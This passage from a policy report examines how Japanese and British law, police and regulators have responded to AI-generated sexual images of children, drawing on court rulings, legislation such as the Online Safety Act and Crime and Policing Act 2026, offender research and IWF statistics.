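Police have also used defamation law, which avoids the argument over whose body an image shows. According to Okumura, the Tokyo District Court held in 2021 that pasting a real person's face into pornography was defamatory because it suggested that the person had appeared in it. In August 2026 police arrested a 32-year-old man on suspicion of both defamation and breaking the child pornography law, over AI-altered images of a 12-year-old girl. Japan Today's *Man arrested for using AI to create nude images* reported that a 17-year-old boy had asked the man to make the images, and that an online group of more than 1,000 people had shared them.

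The age of the person depicted makes a large practical difference. The lawyer Kazuma Higuchi told ENCOUNT (*「好きな子をAVに」 写真1枚で性的動画をAI生成…無料サービスが拡散*, 2026) that someone who makes a sexual deepfake purely for private viewing probably breaks no law. He was discussing a service that told users not to upload photographs of minors. After the Nagoya ruling, a person who keeps such an image of a real child may be committing a crime even if nobody else sees it.

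Japanese police handled 123 cases of sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, compared with 60 in the same period of 2025 and 114 in that whole year, according to National Police Agency figures reported in Jiji Press's *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). The victims included 79 junior high school students and 38 high school students. In 83 cases the suspects were the victims' classmates or schoolmates, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Child sexual deepfakes more than double in Japan in 1st half* (2026), which also draws on Jiji Press. Four cases began with a stranger secretly photographing a child in public.

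These are only the cases police learned of, so part of the increase may reflect greater willingness to report. The blogger 秋山 (Akiyama, 2026) writes in *「好きな子をAV女優に」30万人が使った生成AIサービスから、エロと技術と、最後は愛の話まで* that police had confirmed the use of AI or an image-editing app in only 38 of the 123. If so, headlines that describe all 123 as AI-generated overstate what police confirmed. Police had sent just two suspects to prosecutors by the end of June, while other investigations continued. The suspects' ages may be part of the reason, since Japan does not hold children under 14 criminally responsible.

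All these cases involve a real child whom someone knew, met online or photographed. When a seller on Pixiv invents a child, there is no victim to go to the police and nobody to defame. The rise from 60 cases to 123 therefore does not show whether the trade in images of invented children has grown.

### The argument over reform

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the main children's-rights treaties, urged Japan in 2019 to criminalise sexual images of children who do not exist. Its recommendations carry political weight but do not bind Japanese courts. *Regulating Lolicon*, a law-journal article named after the Japanese term for sexualised drawings of young girls, argues that Japan's treaty obligations already require it to ban such images. Much of the dispute is about a protocol that Japan ratified in 2005, which defines child pornography as any representation "by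 whatever means" of a child in sexual activity. Supporters of a ban can say that a drawing is one such means, while opponents can answer that the text still requires a child.

Children's groups have focused more on AI. *UNICEF Urges Action to Protect Children from AI-Generated Sexual Content* (Buechner, 2026) reports that UNICEF called on governments and AI developers in February 2026 to act against sexualised AI images of children, though the call was global and not specific to Japan. The charity ChildFund Japan has been surveying public opinion to support its proposals. For *生成AI（人工知能）と子どもの人権侵害についての国民意識調査* (2026), interviewers visited homes in 200 places and asked 1,200 people about the "real child" definition and about regulating images of invented children. In May the charity surveyed another 2,060 people, aged 16 to 24, for its report on sexual deepfakes (2026).

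Manga artists, some legislators and free-expression groups oppose extending the law to drawings. One of the best-known opponents is Ken Akamatsu, a manga artist who won a seat in the upper house in 2022. Opponents argue that a drawing of an invented child harms no real child, and that a law broad enough to ban the worst images would also ban serious comics about abuse or adolescence. *An Analysis of the Japanese viewpoint* disputes the first argument and asserts that Japanese virtual pornography has influenced sexual crimes against children. But an offender may seek out such comics because he already has a sexual interest in children, so finding them in his home does not show that they caused his crime.

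In May 2026 a manga artist lost his Google account after uploading old work that was reportedly legal in Japan. At an event held in September by the free-expression group Uguisu Ribbon, the management scholar Masayuki Hatta explained that Google's rules cover manga whether or not a real child appears in it. According to *マンガ原稿をクラウドに上げただけでGoogleアカウントBAN* (石井 [Ishii], 2026), Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand regulate drawings, but countries that clearly include creative works are a minority. This case and the complaints about payment companies' pressure on Pixiv both concern private companies' rules. The case still shows why artists distrust broad definitions, because a reviewer who applies one may never consider a scene's purpose.

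The argument that no real child is harmed is much stronger for drawings than for photo-realistic images. Unlike a cartoon, a convincing synthetic photograph can be mistaken for evidence of a crime, which wastes investigators' time, and it can help people pass off genuine photographs as synthetic. A ban limited to photo-realistic images would cover most of what the BBC described on Patreon and exempt nearly all manga. Legislators would have to define "photo-realistic", and the "semi realistic" image that Patreon removed suggests that this would not be easy.

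Official reforms have so far dealt with images of real children. Tottori (鳥取県), a rural prefecture in western Japan, amended its youth-protection ordinance, effective 1 April 2025. The ordinance expressly treats sexual images made from a real young person's features as child pornography, and bans people from making or supplying such images of young people in the prefecture. In *SNSやAI等のデジタル技術を使った青少年の犯罪被害の防止*, the prefecture called enforcement under the national law insufficient and asked the government to clarify that the law covers these images too. The Nagoya ruling has since partly met that request, but it doesn't provide the certainty of a national rule.

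The national government preferred to rely on existing laws. In May 2025 a legislator asked whether the government's AI bill would help prevent AI-generated child pornography. The minister, Minoru Kiuchi, replied that where existing laws fell short, the government could investigate and issue guidance, according to 国会まるごとナビ's summary of the debate, *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*. A government working group on young people's internet use later proposed, in its outline of the issues, checking current law for gaps and considering whether new legislation was needed.

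By 24 November 2026, a working group at the Children and Families Agency was discussing a more demanding plan. It would require social networks and other services that met certain criteria to assess the risks they pose to children, take protective measures and publish the results. 日本時事新聞's *SNS事業者に子どもへのリスク評価を義務づける案、国の部会が対象を議論* (2026) reports that the draft criteria list six kinds of feature, including endless feeds. The plan is meant to protect children who use these services. Even if it covered Pixiv, it would not criminalize adults there for trading photo-realistic images of children who do not exist.

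## How British police and lawmakers responded

The images the BBC found were already illegal in Britain in June 2023. Making, sharing or possessing a photo-realistic AI image of child sexual abuse was a crime whether or not the child existed, and possessing many kinds of drawings of such abuse was also a crime. Parliament therefore had little need to ban the images themselves, and its later measures dealt with the websites that carry them and the software used to make them.

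### The two legal routes

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take, make, share or advertise an indecent photograph of anyone under 18. In 1994 Parliament extended it to "pseudo-photographs", meaning any image, however made, "which appears to be a photograph". The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 covers simple possession of the same material, with a maximum of five years.

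British law treats an image as showing a child if the person in it appears to be one, so British prosecutors, unlike those in the Tokyo designer's case, never have to prove that a real child existed. British courts have also held that downloading an image counts as "making" it. A British customer who saved a picture from a seller's Patreon page could therefore face the more serious charge of making it, even if the seller lived beyond the reach of the police.

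Drawings, cartoons and other images that nobody would take for a photograph fall under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which bans possession of "prohibited images" of children in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The offence covers only images that are pornographic, are grossly offensive or otherwise obscene, and show certain sexual content listed in the Act, so indecency alone is not enough. The maximum sentence is three years. In a borderline case, a jury might have to decide whether the image looked like a photograph.

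In practice, the photograph laws now cover far more AI images than the law on prohibited images does. In 2025 the IWF classed 8,029 AI images and videos as criminal under the photograph laws and only 82 as prohibited images, about 1% of the total. In the dark-web forum it examined in 2023, prohibited images made up about 14%. The two samples come from different places, but one would expect the share to fall as image generators become more realistic.

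### Reactions in June 2023

Ian Critchley, who led on child safeguarding at the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British forces, called it "outrageous" that some platforms made "huge profits" without taking "moral responsibility". "Huge profits" describes the platforms' business as a whole better than their income from this trade. Patreon then kept between 5% and 12% of what creators earned, so a subscription of $8.30 a month would have brought it a dollar at most. Critchley's complaint still holds, because a company can be responsible for a trade that earns it very little.

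GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, told the BBC that offenders adopt every new technology and that some of them believe the future of child sexual abuse material "lies in AI-generated content". Crawford and Smith reported that police teams investigating online child abuse said they were already coming across such images. The NSPCC told technology companies that there could be "no more excuses for inaction".

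The government pointed to the Online Safety Bill, which it said would force companies to act against all forms of online child sexual abuse, including prohibited images, or face "huge fines". Ministers had introduced the bill in March 2022, more than a year before the BBC's report. It addressed platforms such as Pixiv and Patreon, but not a person running Stable Diffusion on a home computer.

### Critchley's two warnings

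Critchley rejected the idea that synthetic images harm nobody. He warned that an offender could move "from thought, to synthetic, to actually the abuse of a live child", and that a flood of realistic images could slow the search for real victims.

Specialists who work with offenders tend to share the first concern. Denis, responding to the BBC's report, said that sexual fantasy about children reinforces the attraction. The IWF (2026) goes further, stating that AI CSAM "increases the risk of contact offending", meaning the physical abuse of a child. Research on conventional abuse images partly supports these views, but less strongly than the IWF's wording suggests.

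*Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (Michael Seto, Karl Hanson and Kelly Babchishin, 2011) combined studies of men caught for online offences, mostly involving abuse images. About 12% had an official record of an earlier contact offence. In the six studies that used the men's own accounts, 55% admitted one. Researchers also followed 2,630 such men for one and a half to six years, and only 2% were known to have committed a new contact offence. These figures don't show that the images caused the abuse, because a man with a strong sexual interest in children may be more likely both to view the images and to abuse a child.

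Tegan Insoll and colleagues (2022) surveyed people searching for abuse images on the dark web, and about 42% said they had tried to contact children online after viewing such material. That is closer to the sequence Critchley described, but the respondents were anonymous volunteers, and the survey does not show that viewing the material caused the contact. All this research concerns photographs of real abuse. To test the claim about synthetic images, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use them, and follow both groups for years. Synthetic images have not been common long enough for much research of this kind, so Critchley's first warning is plausible but unproven.

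His second warning is based on how investigators work. British police keep a Child Abuse Image Database of millions of known files, and software can check a suspect's device against it within seconds. A newly generated image matches nothing in the database, so it looks like a new photograph of a child nobody has found yet, the kind of image police most urgently need to investigate. If the child was invented, officers waste their time. Offenders also make new images of past victims, which could send police looking for a child who is already safe.

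This reasoning is strong, but measurements of the delay are hard to find. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government wrote only that the extra volume "could affect identification" of victims. AI material is still a small part of the IWF's work. The charity confirmed 311,610 reports of all kinds of CSAM in 2025, and acted on 426 AI reports in the first ten months of that year. But an investigator can spend far longer on one convincing image than on a hundred known ones, so the small share does not show how much time police lose.

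Some people argue instead that synthetic images could do good by displacing real ones, because an offender who can generate what he wants has less reason to pay for photographs of abuse, and perhaps less reason to abuse anyone. In *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic*, Milton Diamond, Eva Jozifkova and Petr Weiss (2011) found that reported child sexual abuse fell after 1989, when pornography of all kinds, including child pornography, became easy to obtain there. They suggested that artificial material might serve the same purpose without using real children.

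The Czech finding is weak support for such a policy. The country was leaving communism at the time, so policing, reporting and much else changed along with the pornography laws. National totals also cannot show whether the people who viewed the material were the ones who stopped offending. Much AI CSAM does not fit the argument's premise that the child is invented. The government's factsheet cites a web page where the IWF found links to AI models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. According to the same factsheet, offenders also use AI images to groom and blackmail children.

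Sheepshanks made a different reply in The Critic, arguing that one of the greatest dangers comes from the sites that host the images, because legal synthetic material gives paedophiles a place to gather on the open web. She found Pixiv users offering one another images of real abuse, which suggests that synthetic material can appear alongside real material and help people find it. Displacement may still happen for some individuals, but it seems unlikely to be the main effect of a public trade like the one on Pixiv.

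### The Online Safety Act and foreign websites

When the IWF published its first count in July 2023, it urged the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to put the subject on the agenda of the AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn. The IWF's forum study followed in October, coincidentally in the same week that the Online Safety Act became law after 19 months in Parliament.

The Online Safety Act applies to foreign companies as well as British ones. It covers a service on which users post content if it has a significant number of UK users or if the UK is one of its target markets. Pixiv and Patreon very probably both qualify. Such a service must assess the risk that people will use it for child sexual abuse offences, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and quickly remove any illegal material it learns of. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million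 or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

These duties began on 17 March 2025, more than 20 months after the government had offered the bill as its answer to the BBC. They suit this trade because they focus on whether a company's systems work, not merely on whether its rules forbid the images. A year earlier, Pixiv had restricted what British accounts could see. But British customers are only one side of the trade, and the Act cannot make Japanese police pursue a seller for something that Japanese law allows.

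Regulations made under the Act in 2026 require certain services to register with the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads British work against serious crime, and to report child sexual abuse content that they have detected and not already reported, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. Patreon already reports to NCMEC, so the exception for content already reported may spare it some duplication. Because the duty covers only content that a company has detected, it does little about companies with poor detection.

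### Hugh Nelson and the law on AI tools

On 28 October 2024 a judge at Bolton Crown Court sentenced Hugh Nelson, aged 27, to 18 years in prison. Customers had sent him ordinary photographs of real children, often children they knew, and he had used software with an AI function to turn the photographs into abuse images. He earned about £5,000 in 18 months. An undercover police officer caught him by posing as a customer in a chatroom.

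Nelson's case shows that existing law could severely punish someone who sold such images. His sentence was well above the ten-year maximum for making them, partly because he had also encouraged other men to rape children, so it does not indicate the usual sentence for AI CSAM. The case proves that one man both made synthetic images and encouraged physical abuse, but not which interest came first, so it does not prove Critchley's scale of offending.

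The law was weaker against the software used to make the images. Offenders take an openly released model and train it further on abuse images, or on pictures of one child, so that it produces what they want more reliably. Some sell these altered models. In February 2025 the Home Office proposed making it a crime to possess, create or distribute such tools, and later that month it put the offence into the Crime and Policing Bill. That November, a minister told the House of Lords that AI-generated abuse material was illegal but the "fine-tuned models" that helped people make it were not (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

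Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* fills that gap for England and Wales by making it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The maximum sentence is five years. A "thing" can be a program, a data file or an online service. The images include pseudo-photographs and most prohibited images, but the separate Scottish version covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs.

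This would let police charge someone who has such a model on their computer but has deleted or encrypted the pictures it made. It would also cover sites that distribute models, but a site that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. People can defend themselves by proving either that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what they had, or that they received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

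The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion is a general image generator that some people misuse, so it would normally fall outside section 72, and the government has said that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". This limit is sensible because a wider offence could have covered anyone with an image generator. The offence is harder to apply to models that hobbyists have adapted for adult pornography but that can also produce abuse images. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had adapted the model to produce abuse images.

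Two other parts of the Act affect the trade. One extends the ban on "paedophile manuals", written guidance on abusing children, to guidance on making AI CSAM. The old offence expressly excluded pseudo-photographs, and the IWF had found guides to making AI CSAM circulating by March 2023. The other makes it a crime to run, maintain or moderate an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. Because prosecutors must prove intention, this offence is aimed at people who organise abuse forums and would not apply to Patreon for failing to notice a seller.

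### Authorised testing of models

On 12 November 2025 the government proposed to let approved organisations test whether AI models can produce abuse images. Under existing law, a developer who tests whether a new model will make CSAM creates an illegal image if it does. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), named AI companies and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The government also promised that a group of experts would design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

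Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, said the change "could be a vital step" towards making products safe before release. The Act allows ministers to protect authorised testers, which gives companies that care about the problem a lawful way to check their work. It does not require developers to have their models tested, so careless companies can ignore the scheme.

### What had come into force by August 2026

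The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but most of it did not take effect that day. A first group of provisions took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a note for police forces by the law firm DWF. The offence on AI tools was not among them. Under section 255 of the Act, that offence takes effect in England and Wales only when the Home Secretary or another secretary of state makes regulations to start it. Ministers in Scotland and the Justice Department in Northern Ireland decide when their own versions begin.

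| Measure | Maximum sentence | Position in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making or sharing photo-realistic AI CSAM | 10 years | In force since before 2023 |
| Possessing photo-realistic AI CSAM | 5 years | In force since before 2023 |
| Possessing a prohibited image | 3 years | In force since before 2023 |
| Making, possessing or supplying an AI tool for CSAM | 5 years | Passed, not in force |
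| Possessing a guide to making AI CSAM | 3 years | Passed, not in force |
| Running an online service to facilitate child sexual abuse | 10 years | Passed, not in force |
| Authorised testing of models | None | Power in force, further regulations needed |

The power in the last row, to create a defence for testers, has existed since 29 June, but testers have no protection until ministers use it. Both Houses must first approve the regulations, according to a UK Parliament memorandum on the bill. So in late August 2026, eighteen months after the Home Office first proposed the offence, a person in England could still lawfully possess a model altered to produce child abuse images, provided they had none of the images.

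### What the IWF's figures measure

The government relied heavily on the IWF's figures when it argued for these laws, and its factsheet does not mention the BBC's investigation. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. The increase came entirely from videos, which rose from 13 to 3,443. Still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to just under 4,600.

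The totals can also change quickly within a year. In the first ten months of 2025 the IWF counted 5,560 images and videos, down from 6,459 in the same months of 2024. Unless it later revised those figures, it must have found nearly 2,500 more in November and December, close to a third of the year's total. Offenders may have become more active that winter, but it is at least as likely that analysts found a forum or collection containing a large amount of material. The IWF itself says its totals depend partly on where its analysts are looking.

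The IWF counts AI reports by web page rather than by image. The number of reports more than doubled between those two ten-month periods, from 199 to 426, while the number of images and videos fell.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported in October that the IWF had identified 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. These figures count only still images, so they are not comparable with the total of 8,029, which includes videos. Part of the increase is a rebound from a low count in 2025, but the IWF also found nearly as many images in those six months as in all of 2024, when it found roughly 7,000.
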